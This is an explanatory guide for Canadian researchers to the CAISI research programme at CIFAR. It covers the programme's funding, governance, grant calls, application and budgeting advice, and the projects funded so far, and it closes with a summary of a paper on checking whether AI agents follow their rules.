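# The Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at CIFAR as a route for Canadian researchers

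## How Canada funds AI safety research through CIFAR

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI) is a federal body that studies how advanced AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. The Canadian government launched it in Montréal on November 12, 2024, a year after Britain and the United States announced similar institutes. It is separate from the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has the same initials.

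CAISI has no regulatory power. Its role is to fund research and inform policy, according to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025). A dedicated office inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners. Other organisations do most of the research, in two streams that the government set out in its launch release, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Government of Canada, 2024).

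### Two streams and two ways in

CAISI's investigator-led research runs through the CAISI Research Program at CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. CIFAR is a Toronto charity that funds researchers and brings them together across disciplines. It has also coordinated the federal government's national AI strategy since 2017, according to CIFAR's *Federal government announces support for AI priorities* (2024). Researchers propose the questions and compete for money to answer them. They normally stay in their university posts and hold grants there for particular projects.

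The National Research Council (NRC), the federal government's research organisation, runs the government-directed research. Its projects serve government priorities such as cybersecurity, or joint work with safety institutes abroad. By late 2025 CAISI had started 13 of these projects, on subjects including deepfake detection, safe robotic automation and the risks of autonomous AI agents, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister.

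The usual way into that second kind of work is a public-service job. National Research Council Canada (NRC)'s *AI Safety Lab Lead (RCO)* advertises a mid-career post setting up and running a new CAISI-funded laboratory to evaluate advanced AI systems. NRC's *AI Evaluation Specialist (CS-2)* advertises a more hands-on role in the same lab. NRC's *Jobs available now* lists the lead's job as posted on November 11, 2026. Grant holders have more say over their research questions than employees of the lab, who work on what the government needs evaluated, but they have less security because their funding ends with the project.

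Professors can evidently also do work for the government stream without joining the public service. The University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* reports that academics wrote the guidance CAISI published in late 2026 on keeping AI agents from causing harm beyond their assigned tasks.

### From the department to a university

Federal money reaches a campus in two steps. ISED first pays CIFAR under a contribution agreement. A federal contribution is a conditional payment, so the recipient has to meet agreed terms, account for the spending and accept audits. According to the agreement's entry in *Grants and Contributions*, the Government of Canada's spending register, Ottawa expects the funded research to give Canadian policy makers usable knowledge about AI safety, and to help train highly qualified people and keep them in the country.

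CIFAR then runs competitions and funds the winning projects, most of them at universities. A professor with a grant therefore deals with CIFAR and the university's research office, and has no direct agreement with the department.

When CAISI launched, Hemmadi (2024) reported in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* that CIFAR's funding would also help the three National AI Institutes hire staff scientists for safety work. These institutes, Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto, are non-profit research centres with close ties to nearby universities, and they carry out much of the national AI strategy. A staff position at one of them is another option for researchers who want neither a faculty job nor a government one, though it is much less visible than the grant calls.

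The institutes also host most of the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. A Chair is a researcher, usually a professor, who receives long-term federal money through CIFAR to run a research programme and train students, as McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* explains. The Chairs' budget is separate from CAISI's, but many of the people who run the safety programme are Chairs.

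### Three budget figures

Two different sums of $50 million appear in accounts of CAISI, along with a $27 million that is part of the earlier one.

The earlier $50 million is CAISI's five-year launch budget. Ottawa announced it in April 2024 and again at the launch in November. It pays for all of CAISI: the office at ISED, the NRC's projects and CIFAR's programme.

CIFAR's research programme has $27 million, a little over half of the whole budget (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). If that runs over the same five years as the whole budget, it comes to about $5.4 million a year. Spending started well below that rate, with $2.4 million awarded across 12 projects in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). Much of the $27 million was probably still uncommitted at that point, although staff scientists and administration will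 have taken some of it.

The government promised the other $50 million in June 2026, when it published its new AI strategy, "AI for All". The money is meant to "expand the capabilities" of CAISI, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Taken at face value, the promise doubles the institute's funding to $100 million. The strategy covers five years, but it has no separate schedule for the CAISI money.

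Neither Ottawa nor CIFAR has published how much of the expansion will go to CIFAR. The commitment has three purposes: tracking emerging risks, advancing technical research and conducting transparent evaluations of AI models. Research grants would fit under the second, but the Prime Minister's Office mentioned only the evaluations when it announced the strategy, and the most visible hiring since then has been for the NRC's new lab. CIFAR's president, Stephen Toope, welcomed the strategy in University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*, but he was praising its support for research and talent in general. Until Ottawa or CIFAR publishes a split, it is safest for applicants to plan around only what remains of the $27 million.

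### Who runs the programme

CIFAR appointed two co-directors in December 2024. Nicolas Papernot is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute who works on the security and privacy of machine learning, including how to remove particular data from a trained model. Catherine Régis is a law professor at the Université de Montréal and a member of Mila who works on AI governance, human rights and the regulation of AI in health care. Both are Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. Their backgrounds fit the programme's interest in "sociotechnical" problems, which arise from how an AI system and the people and institutions around it affect one another.

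The program's co-directors chair the CAISI Research Council. CIFAR's descriptions of the Council's role differ slightly. Brooks (2024), in *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*, wrote that it would meet monthly to set priorities and make funding decisions. Elsewhere, CIFAR describes its role as advice and guidance. The Council probably makes the choices in practice, while CIFAR, which signed the agreement with Ottawa, remains formally responsible for them.

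*CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) lists eleven Council members as of February 2025, including the co-directors. Eight came from the National AI Institutes: three from Vector, three from Mila and two from Amii. The others were Elissa Strome, who directs the national AI strategy at CIFAR; Joel Martin, the NRC's chief digital research officer; and Mathias Lécuyer, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia. Five of the eleven were AI Chairs. No member came from ISED or an AI company.

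Most members represent one of the partner organisations, but CIFAR filled three "member at large" seats through an open call in late 2024. CIFAR invited anyone active in Canadian AI, from any discipline or sector, to send a CV and a statement of up to 250 words. The only criteria in the notice were interest and expertise in AI safety. The seats carried a small annual honorarium.

This is a small group, and the institutes that dominate it also supply applicants. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist who founded Mila, leads one of the first projects to win a grant. Some overlap is hard to avoid because the field is young and Canada has three large AI institutes. Still, Lécuyer was the only researcher on the 2025 list in a position comparable to that of someone at a university with no tie to any of the institutes.

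### How independent it is

Davidson, writing for CIFAR, calls the programme "independent", which seems fair for individual projects. Researchers choose what to propose, a mostly academic council judges the proposals, and CIFAR is a charity outside the public service. Lowey reported that the programme would generally make its results public and open source, which also makes it harder for a funder to suppress an unwelcome finding.

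Government priorities shape the programme at a higher level. ISED's office oversees CAISI's research agenda as a whole, the contribution agreement sets expected results, and the NRC has a seat on the Council. Ottawa can also add a topic directly. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced a partnership with Britain on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. It put $1 million into the Alignment Project, an international fund that the UK AI Security Institute leads, and the Canadian share goes through CIFAR. Few researchers in the field would object to the subject, but its origin in an agreement between two governments shows that governments can choose what the programme studies. The programme also depends on a single funder, so the government's next decision about its budget will affect its independence more than any wording on CIFAR's website.

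### What the co-directors chose to fund

In a February 2025 webinar, Papernot and Régis explained what the programme would cover at first. According to Lowey, they put known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, privacy breaches and discrimination, ahead of the longer-term possibility of an AI far more intelligent than people threatening humanity's survival. They ruled out research on AI's environmental effects, such as energy use, to concentrate a limited budget on safety.

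They used the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science that Bengio led with input from 96 researchers and officials, to guide their choice of topics. The report was much broader than the co-directors' opening list. *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks* (Hemmadi, 2025) described the report's 298 pages as covering bias and privacy, but also AI assistance with cyberattacks and disease, and agents that act in ways they should not. The report also found that developers do not really know why their models behave as they do.

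The programme never excluded existential risk, either. At the launch, Strome told Hemmadi that it would start with immediate concerns such as bias and disinformation, but that CAISI "can't ignore" existential risks. By January 2026, Davidson was listing the loss of human control over increasingly autonomous systems among the problems the programme aims to address. The 2025 webinar therefore need not deter researchers who study how to keep control of AI agents. The same reassurance does not extend to environmental research, which is not on the 2026 list.

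### The worry about adoption

The programme began just as governments were losing enthusiasm for AI safety. The Paris summit of February 2025 gave more weight than earlier summits to innovation and the use of AI by businesses and public services. The press release for CAISI's launch had presented the institute as part of a package that included the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. That bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament. In May his successor's government created an AI ministry under Evan Solomon and planned to stress AI's economic potential at that year's G7 summit.

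According to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*, a Canadian Press story from June 2025, Régis admitted that the shift worried her but said Canada could use its strength in research as a form of soft power. In February, she and Papernot had made the more practical argument that people will not use AI they think is unsafe, so a government that wants adoption needs safety research. "Safety is a prerequisite to being able to adopt AI," Papernot said. This is a sensible argument for a publicly funded programme to make, but it works best for harms that customers notice, such as leaked data or wrong answers, and gives much less reason to study dangers that would not slow sales.

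Before the new strategy came out, Bloc Québécois MP Luc Thériault pressed officials on whether Canada would back a treaty on superintelligent AI. Mark Schaan, a senior official in the industry department, did not commit to one but pointed to CAISI and a planned pillar on protecting Canadians, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*.

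The June 2026 strategy largely adopted the co-directors' argument. It states that trust "is not a brake on innovation" and puts protection first among its six pillars. It also aims to raise business adoption of AI from about 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034. The budget gives a better idea of the balance between safety and adoption. Swensrude (2026), in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*, reported total spending of $2.3 billion, of which CAISI's $50 million is about 2 percent. A single regional programme to speed up adoption and commercialisation gets $500 million.

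Ottawa turned towards adoption but did not abandon safety. In September 2026 it committed $150 million to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit in Montréal, which is trying to build a new kind of AI model (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). That commitment to a single organisation is more than five times what CIFAR received for its whole programme. In November Ottawa signed an international declaration on AI safety and security with other countries and developers including Anthropic and OpenAI (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

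## Choosing a call and applying

Researchers can apply to the CAISI programme only when CIFAR opens a call for proposals. Each call has its own rules and is usually open for about six weeks. CIFAR has run four so far, and Canadians could also apply to the Alignment Project, a British-led fund to which CIFAR contributes. None of these appears to be open in December 2026.

CIFAR's own grants are of two kinds. A Catalyst Project is a small research grant for one or a few professors. The first ten received $100,000 each (Brooks, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, 2025). A Solution Network is a team of up to six people from different disciplines who must produce a working tool or practice. The first two networks received $700,000 each (Brooks, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*, 2025).

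| Call | Amount and length | Who could lead | What it excluded | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Projects, 2025 | $100,000 for one year, supporting up to two postdocs | Researchers at Canadian universities, judging by the winners | Research on AI's environmental effects | Winners announced June 4, 2025 |
| Solution Networks, 2025 | $700,000 over two years | Two co-directors, with up to four other members | Research on AI's environmental effects | March 4 to April 15, 2025 |
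| Alignment Project, 2025 | Up to £1 million per project; Canadians funded through CIFAR got $165,000 for one year, with a possible second | Researchers from any relevant discipline | Work outside AI alignment | July 30 to September 10, 2025 |
| Sociotechnical Catalyst Projects, October 2025 | Up to $70,000 a year for up to two years | One or two faculty members at Canadian universities, the lead with expertise in the social sciences or humanities | Anyone without a Canadian faculty affiliation, as an investigator | October 3 to November 14, 2025 |
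| Solution Networks, 2026 | Up to three networks; amount probably close to 2025's | Two co-directors, with up to four other members | Purely technical work, and work aimed mainly at new knowledge | Closed April 21, 2026 |

The environmental exclusion is the programme-wide one that Lowey reported.

The Alignment Project's maximum grant of £1 million is a misleading guide to what a Canadian might get. That limit applied to any project in a fund of more than £15 million, while CIFAR put in up to $1 million for Canadian research (Davidson, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, 2025). CIFAR's money went to four projects at $165,000 each (Brooks, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, 2026). That is less than a tenth of the maximum, which BetaKit converted to $1.8 million (*Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*). The four first-year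 grants total $660,000, so the rest of CIFAR's $1 million would cover a full second year for only two projects unless another funder helps.

The winners also got computing resources and expert support. For a technical project, these could matter as much as the cash, since Amazon Web Services had offered the fund up to £5 million in computing credits.

Applicants first sent an expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full application with a "Research Sponsor", according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The UK institute planned to decide within the following five weeks, but CIFAR did not announce the Canadian projects until February 19, 2026, more than five months after the first deadline.

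### What is open now

CIFAR does not seem to have opened a safety call since the Solution Network competition that closed in April 2026. In June, CIFAR's page on Catalyst grants listed past awards and a contact for questions about "upcoming" calls, but no open call.

Applicants should be wary of grant aggregators. Granted AI's *CIFAR AI Safety Catalyst Grants for Sociotechnical AI Research* gives a deadline of November 14, 2026, which looks like the 2025 deadline with the year changed. The same listing gives January 2026 as the decision date, ten months before that deadline.

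Both Solution Network calls closed in April, so spring 2027 is a reasonable guess for the next one. The timing is uncertain, partly because CIFAR's share of the new federal money is still unknown.

The Alignment Project is closed too. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the institute considered a similar programme unlikely in 2026 but expected to offer other academic grants. Its existing Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project and takes applications from universities and non-profits outside Britain. Canadians should check whether the fund is accepting proposals before planning around it.

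### Which call fits

Future calls may have different rules, but the most recent ones are the best guide available. An applicant can work through them in this order.

1. Does the applicant have a faculty affiliation at a Canadian university? Every principal investigator on an October 2025 Catalyst Project needed one. Solution Networks are looser. Members can come from universities, government or industry, and Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR*, a notice of the 2026 call for the university's own researchers, has no rule that the co-directors must be professors. CIFAR pays no stipend to members from government or industry, however.

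2. What is the applicant's discipline? The lead investigator in the October call had to have expertise in the social sciences or humanities, which CIFAR defined broadly enough to include law, economics and philosophy. A computer scientist could be the second investigator.

3. Is the main aim to learn something or to build something that people will use? Research questions belong in a Catalyst Project. For the 2026 Solution Networks, CIFAR refused to consider proposals that were purely technical or whose primary goal was new knowledge. A better algorithm for spotting cloned voices would have failed on its own. A version for bank call centres, with a procedure for what staff do when it flags a caller, would have had a chance.

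4. How many people does the work need? One or two investigators can run a Catalyst Project and list others as collaborators. A Solution Network has two co-directors and up to four more core members.

5. Does anyone on the team belong to Amii, Mila or the Vector Institute? The 2026 networks needed at least one such member, and a staff position counted as well as a faculty one. The October Catalyst call had no such rule, so it suited researchers far from Edmonton, Montréal and Toronto better. Finding a partner at an institute may get easier, since the federal strategy of June 2026 pledged money for roughly 70 more research appointments through the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program, as McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reported.

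The 2026 networks also had to fit one of two streams. Teams in the stream on synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, audio or video) needed a technical expert and someone from the social sciences, humanities or law, and most of their members had to be in Canada. Teams in the Global South stream needed at least one member in Canada and one in the place where people would use the solution. CIFAR preferred teams with members from two or more countries in the Global South.

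Two of these rules exclude most people who might be interested. The faculty rule prevents students, postdocs and independent researchers from leading a Catalyst Project. The rule against purely technical or knowledge-first networks excludes much ordinary academic research, including most of what computer scientists publish.

Since the Alignment Project stopped taking applications in September 2025, no call has let a computer scientist lead a purely technical safety project. CIFAR may well fix this with another general Catalyst round, because the first one funded a lot of technical work. Until then, a machine learning professor's most realistic options are to join a social scientist's Catalyst proposal or to help build a network around a tool.

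### How a student or postdoc gets in

People without a faculty post join the programme by working on someone else's grant. The 2025 Catalyst grants supported up to two postdocs per project, who became CIFAR AI Safety Postdoctoral Fellows and joined a community of early-career AI safety researchers. In the October call, CIFAR also offered to help winners recruit postdocs, and winners could spend the grant on students and other trainees.

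One good time to approach a professor is before the deadline. CIFAR asked October applicants for the CVs of "known trainees", so a professor can name a student or postdoc in the proposal. Someone who helps draft the methods section and appears in the budget is in a much stronger position than someone who contacts the professor after the award.

The other moment is just after CIFAR announces the winners. It publishes their names, universities and project summaries, and new grant holders have to start quickly. A short email offering a skill the project clearly needs, such as running survey experiments or testing language models, will probably work better than a general enquiry. The professor still hires under the university's rules, and the job lasts only as long as the grant funding.

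People at non-profits and companies can be collaborators. One project from the October call includes researchers at FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

### The October 2025 application, step by step

CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* describes the whole process for the October call and is the best guide for preparing a future Catalyst application.

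Applicants first had to choose a question. CIFAR wanted work on the risks of "leading-edge frontier models", the most capable AI systems of the day, and their social, political, ethical, legal and economic effects. It suggested topics under four headings: governance and public engagement, risk and foresight, ethics and value alignment, and synthetic content. These ranged from what AI regulators can learn from nuclear or aviation safety to how chatbots affect the people who talk to them. CIFAR welcomed other topics, but every applicant had to explain how the project addressed CAISI's research priorities.

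The project description came next and was limited to seven pages, excluding references. It had to cover objectives, methods or theoretical approach, expected outcomes, a timetable and milestones. Applicants also had to explain why the work was original and how it might benefit society, for example by informing policy or reducing a harm. Those who needed a lot of computing power had to describe how they would get it.

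The team section was only half a page, so much of the evidence about the team had to come from the CVs. CIFAR wanted one for every applicant, collaborator and known trainee. It strongly encouraged partnerships between social scientists and technical researchers and offered to introduce people who lacked a partner. That offer is worth taking up early, because a collaborator who joins in the last week can't do much to shape the methods.

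The timetable was tight. Applicants had six weeks to write their applications, from October 3 to November 14. CIFAR expected to decide in January 2026 and required projects to begin before March 31, the end of the federal financial year. A successful applicant who still had to advertise for a postdoc would have had about two months to start the project.

Universities commonly review grant applications before they go out, which takes time out of those six weeks, although CIFAR's call has no rule about internal review. For the 2026 Solution Network call, which had an April 21 deadline, Memorial University expected complete applications to reach its humanities and social sciences faculty by April 7 and its central research office by April 16. On a similar schedule, an October applicant would have had four weeks to write instead of six. Internal deadlines vary between universities, so it helps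 to email the local grants office first.

Applicants then uploaded a single PDF, in English or French, to CIFAR's online portal. The Research Council and outside experts judged the proposals.

Winners must send CIFAR a report after the first year and another within 45 days of the project's end. They also give the Council a short online presentation and present at the programme's annual meeting, with travel paid by CIFAR. This is little work for $140,000, but a professor working alone should still allow a few weeks for it over the two years.

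### A budget for the full $140,000

The maximum grant is $70,000 a year for two years, which does not cover a full-time postdoc at the top of the pay range. The University of Toronto's *Call for Proposals* for its 2025 Schmidt fellowships, which train scientists and engineers to use AI, offered $85,000 a year in salary and $11,000 in benefits. That total of $96,000 is $26,000 more than the maximum annual grant.

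Half a postdoc does fit. CIFAR covers staff for the portion of their time that they spend on the project, so two grants can share one person. A project that also needs as much computing as the rules allow might look like this:

| Item | Each year | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| Half of one postdoc's salary and benefits | $48,000 | $96,000 |
| Computing, at the 20% cap | $14,000 | $28,000 |
| Travel, survey participants, software and everything else | $8,000 | $16,000 |
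| Total | $70,000 | $140,000 |

The cap on computing is a share of the project's costs, so a $100,000 project could spend only $20,000 on it. Many social scientists need far less. A historian who spent nothing on computing could move the $14,000 a year into salary and pay for about 65 percent of the same postdoc.

Postdocs in the humanities often earn less than the Toronto fellows. If one cost $60,000 a year with benefits, the grant would pay for the whole position and leave $10,000 a year for other expenses. The 2025 Catalyst grant of $100,000 was supposed to support up to two postdocs, but at Toronto's rate it would have covered only one, with $4,000 left over.

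The grant pays for direct research costs. General university overhead is not on the list of eligible expenses, so a professor whose university normally takes a percentage of grants should settle this with the university before finalizing the budget.

Applicants seem to have little reason to ask for less than the maximum. CIFAR funded eight projects, though it had anticipated funding up to six (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). The awards totalled over $1 million, and eight full grants would have come to $1.12 million, so the average award was close to the limit.

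### How the scoring works

CIFAR published a weight for each of its five criteria. Two hypothetical proposals, each with marks out of 100, show how the weights affect the result. Proposal A is a brilliant theoretical idea from a distinguished scholar working alone, with a vague paragraph on who might benefit. Proposal B is a solid but less original study by a lawyer and a computer scientist, with a regulator ready to use the results.

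| Criterion | Weight | A's mark | A's points | B's mark | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality and significance | 25% | 90 | 22.5 | 70 | 17.5 |
| Potential societal impact | 35% | 40 | 14 | 80 | 28 |
| Research excellence of the applicants | 15% | 90 | 13.5 | 70 | 10.5 |
| Feasibility | 15% | 80 | 12 | 75 | 11.25 |
| Multidisciplinary team | 10% | 30 | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 100% | | 65 | | 75.25 |

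Proposal A scores higher than B on three of the five criteria, but its total is more than ten points lower, mostly because of its low mark for societal impact. Raising that mark from 40 to 70 would bring A's total to 75.5, slightly above B's. Raising the team mark from 30 to 80 by bringing in a good technical partner would add only 5 points. A scholar with limited time should therefore work on impact first, ideally by finding a ministry, court, hospital or community group that wants the answer and asking what form would be useful.

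The weights also help less well-known applicants. Track record counts for 15 percent of the total, so a 20-mark lead on it adds only 3 points, which a rival can offset by scoring about 9 marks higher on impact.

Real judging is unlikely to be this mechanical. CIFAR gave no passing mark, and a council can balance topics or regions when it chooses among close proposals. A psychologist won in the October round as the only person named on his project, so a researcher can succeed without named collaborators. The success rate is unknown because the announcements of winners do not give the number of applicants.

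### Likely ways to fail

Some of the risks to an application come from stated rules. An October Catalyst proposal broke the rules if it had three principal investigators, a lead who was a computer scientist with no expertise in the social sciences or humanities, more than seven pages of description, or a computing budget above 20 percent. Applicants who uploaded everything to the portal also had to press "submit" for the application to count. For the 2026 Solution Networks, CIFAR ruled out any proposal that did not focus on reducing the safety risks of advanced AI systems at scale, which would exclude a team with a useful tool for some older, simpler kind of software.

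The other risks are inferred from the criteria and the dates. The most likely is probably that a good research proposal treats societal impact as an afterthought. A related risk is proposing a topic in general AI ethics, such as bias in a bank's old credit-scoring formula, that has no clear connection to the newest models. No rule forbids such a proposal, but reviewers could fairly mark it down.

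Applicants can also easily lose marks on feasibility. Reviewers have reason to doubt a budget that assumes a full-time postdoc on $70,000 a year, or a plan that depends on hiring a stranger within two months. Naming a trainee who is ready to start partly addresses that doubt. The equivalent weakness in a Solution Networks application is a tool with no committed user, since a team can hardly show that it will put a solution into practice if nobody has agreed to try it.

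## What has been funded and what it has produced

Between June 2025 and March 2026, CIFAR announced 24 projects worth up to $4.18 million. Most are too recent to have produced much. The clearest finished result is a November 2026 paper on checking whether AI agents follow their rules. The best-known tool, which looks for foreign disinformation, already has a regular user and is now a start-up's product.

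The investigators' names below come from CIFAR's announcements, which Brooks wrote for the first three rounds and Davidson for the fourth. A dagger (†) marks a Canada CIFAR AI Chair.

| Announced | Subject | Investigators |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Detecting foreign influence campaigns (CIPHER) | Matthew Taylor† (Alberta), Brian McQuinn (Regina) |
| June 2025 | Keeping planted falsehoods out of knowledge graphs, the stores of linked facts behind search tools | Ebrahim Bagheri (Toronto), Jian Tang† (HEC Montréal, McGill), Benjamin Fung (McGill) |
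| June 2025 | Inferring the hidden reasons behind statements | Yoshua Bengio† (Montréal) |
| June 2025 | Explicit content and memorised private data in diffusion models, the type behind many image generators | Mijung Park† (UBC) |
| June 2025 | Using debate to improve how AI agents reason about norms | Gillian Hadfield† (Johns Hopkins; Toronto, on leave) |
| June 2025 | Automated attacks that find weaknesses in language models | Gauthier Gidel† (Montréal) |
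| June 2025 | Safety systems for self-driving chemistry labs | Alán Aspuru-Guzik† (Toronto) |
| June 2025 | Safety testing for AI in robotics, coding and driving | Foutse Khomh† (Polytechnique Montréal), Lei Ma† and Randy Goebel (Alberta) |
| June 2025 | Programmers' control over AI coding tools | Jackie Chi Kit Cheung† and Jin Guo (McGill) |
| June 2025 | Rules for AI agents | Sheila McIlraith† (Toronto) |
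| November 2025 | Solution Network on fake evidence in courts | Co-directors Ebrahim Bagheri (Toronto) and Maura Grossman (Waterloo, York); Karen Eltis (Ottawa), Jacquelyn Burkell (Western), Vered Shwartz† (UBC), Yuntian Deng (Waterloo) |
| November 2025 | Solution Network on bias against speakers of Nigerian Pidgin | Co-directors Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari (York) and Blessing Ogbuokiri (Brock); Wenhu Chen† (Waterloo), Collins Nnalue Udanor and Thomas-Michael Emeka Chukwumezie (Nigeria), Deborah Damilola Adeyemo (Ibadan) |
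| February 2026 | Game theory for controlling groups of AI agents | Zhijing Jin† (Toronto) |
| February 2026 | Whether corrective training can fix a misbehaving model | Linglong Kong† (Alberta) |
| February 2026 | Simulated physics data as a test of how models learn | Yonatan Kahn (Toronto) |
| February 2026 | Measuring very rare failures | Bei Jiang† (Alberta) |
| March 2026 | Correcting false beliefs in English and French | Jean-François Godbout (Montréal), Nina Wang (York), Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (Cornell), Kellin Pelrine (FAR.AI), Matt Kowal (Goodfire), Taylor Lynn Curtis (Mila) |
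| March 2026 | Indigenous community governance of AI | Victoria Lemieux (UBC), Jacob Taylor (First Nations University), Robin Billy (Secwepemc Nation), Ethan Clark (Nationsfirst Technologies) |
| March 2026 | Aligning models with many people's preferences | Clemens Possnig and Elliot Creager (Waterloo), Rohit Lamba (Cornell) |
| March 2026 | Repeated chatbot conversations and political attitudes | Semra Sevi and Can Mekik (Toronto) |
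| March 2026 | Building social context into language models | Matt Ratto and Zhijing Jin† (Toronto) |
| March 2026 | Certifying AI for professional roles | Jesse Perla, Kevin Leyton-Brown† and Serena Wang (UBC) |
| March 2026 | Chatbot empathy in health care | Michael Inzlicht (Toronto) |
| March 2026 | Safeguards against AI persuasion in public consultations | Seth Wynes and Sam Johnson (Waterloo) |

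CIFAR does not appear to have announced the winners of the 2026 Solution Network call. In June, the latest news on its page for the Networks was the November 2025 launch. CIFAR announced the first call's winners seven months after the deadline. A similar wait would put the new announcement in late November 2026, so the lack of one is not yet a sign of trouble.

### Where the $27 million is going

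Davidson reported $2.4 million for 2025, made up of ten Catalyst Projects at $100,000 each and two Networks at $700,000 each. The four Alignment Project grants, at $165,000 each, add $660,000, and the eight sociotechnical projects add between $1 million and $1.12 million. The total is between $4.06 million and $4.18 million, or about 15 percent of CIFAR's $27 million.

The true share is probably a little lower because, as Brooks noted, the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a federal body that funds research in developing countries, is paying part of the cost of the Pidgin Network. But second-year funding for the Alignment Project grants could add as much as $340,000. Three new Networks at the same cost as the earlier ones would add $2.1 million and bring the total to about $6.3 million.

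Some of the rest pays for work at the three National AI Institutes, though CIFAR has not published a breakdown. In a summary of the programme's 2025 Year in Review, Davidson credits the programme with more than 55 experts and 12 projects. Davidson also highlights Mila's AI Safety Studio, which is developing safeguards for users of companion chatbots, and a Vector Institute study of the reliability of 11 leading AI models. The ten Catalyst Projects and two Networks account for all 12 projects and all $2.4 million, so any programme money for the Studio and the Vector study must be in addition to that sum.

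Amii has also built a safety team. Lefaivre Škopac (2026), in *Amii Trust & Safety*, described five people: a programme lead, two applied research scientists, a machine learning engineer and a postdoc. If each costs $150,000 a year with benefits, which is a guess, the team costs $750,000 a year. Three teams of that size would cost $9 million over four years and leave roughly $14 million for later calls, computing and administration. A more precise estimate is difficult because the institutes also have other federal money. In June 2026, McLauchlan reported new commitments of over $200 million to the three institutes and CAISI together.

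### Chairs and newcomers

Chairs dominated the early rounds, and so did members of the National AI Institutes.

| Round | Projects | With a Chair | With a member of a National AI Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst, June 2025 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Solution Networks, November 2025 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment Project, February 2026 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Sociotechnical Catalyst, March 2026 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 17 | 18 |

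There are few Chairs. The Logic (2026) put the total at 143 in May, and only 17 of them appear on these projects.

All ten projects funded in the first Catalyst round included a Chair, which looks discouraging for a newcomer without one. But outsiders don't know who applied, so they can't tell whether the Research Council prefers Chairs or whether most proposals included one. If 90 percent of the proposals had included a Chair, a council picking ten at random would have chosen ten with Chairs about 35 percent of the time. If only half had included one, this would have happened about once in a thousand tries.

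The drop to two in eight is also weak evidence that the Council changed its mind, because most Chairs are computer scientists and few could have led a sociotechnical project.

Outside the sociotechnical round, only one project has no Chair, and Kahn, a physicist, leads it. A newcomer in law, psychology or economics can reasonably apply without a Chair. A newcomer in machine learning should look for one as a partner, though the Chair need not lead. Neither Network has a Chair as co-director. Bagheri, who is not a Chair and has no institute affiliation in CIFAR's lists, is on two winning teams, each with a Chair among the other members.

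Postdocs can get some credit too. In describing the institute's Catalyst work, Lefaivre Škopac named James Benoit, a postdoc at Amii, alongside two Chairs, although Benoit was not among the investigators CIFAR announced.

The 24 projects are unevenly spread across Canada, with University of Toronto researchers on ten of them. Alberta, UBC and Waterloo have four each, Université de Montréal and York three, and McGill two. Seven other Canadian institutions have one each. None of the investigators is at a university in Manitoba or Atlantic Canada, and all the Québec universities represented are in Montréal.

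By a rough count, eleven of the 24 projects try to make AI models more reliable or better aligned, and six deal with misinformation, persuasion or fake content. Four concern particular settings, such as laboratories and health care, and three are about governance or fairness.

### A fast way to check an agent's rules

McIlraith's project has produced the most complete piece of research so far, *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026). The team, whose senior member is McIlraith, credits an AI Safety Catalyst Grant in the paper.

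Companies give AI agents far more rules than the agents can reliably follow. Even when an agent does follow its rules, it leaves no record of which ones it followed. Pitis and colleagues estimate that more than 2,000 distinct rules applied to MyCity, New York City's chatbot. They also cite an earlier test in which models followed over 90 percent of instructions when given one, but under 60 percent when given six.

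They use a second, small model to check the agent's output. Someone first turns each rule into a yes/no question, such as whether a reply cites the regulation it applies. The checker processes the conversation and the agent's reply once, then outputs "yes", "no" or "not applicable" separately for each question. The design prevents one question from affecting the answer to another, so adding rules doesn't change the results for existing ones. Processing the text only once also makes the checker fast. On a single data-centre chip, it checked 1,000 rules against about 4,000 tokens of text (roughly 3,000 words) in 1.81 seconds.

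To train the checker, the team built a dataset of 394,000 labelled examples covering more than 321,000 criteria. After further training on the task, the checker beat GPT-5.4, a much more general OpenAI model, on a synthetic test with 52 criteria drawn from five regulations. On another test, it was better than a specialised model of the same size at detecting when an agent had broken a rule.

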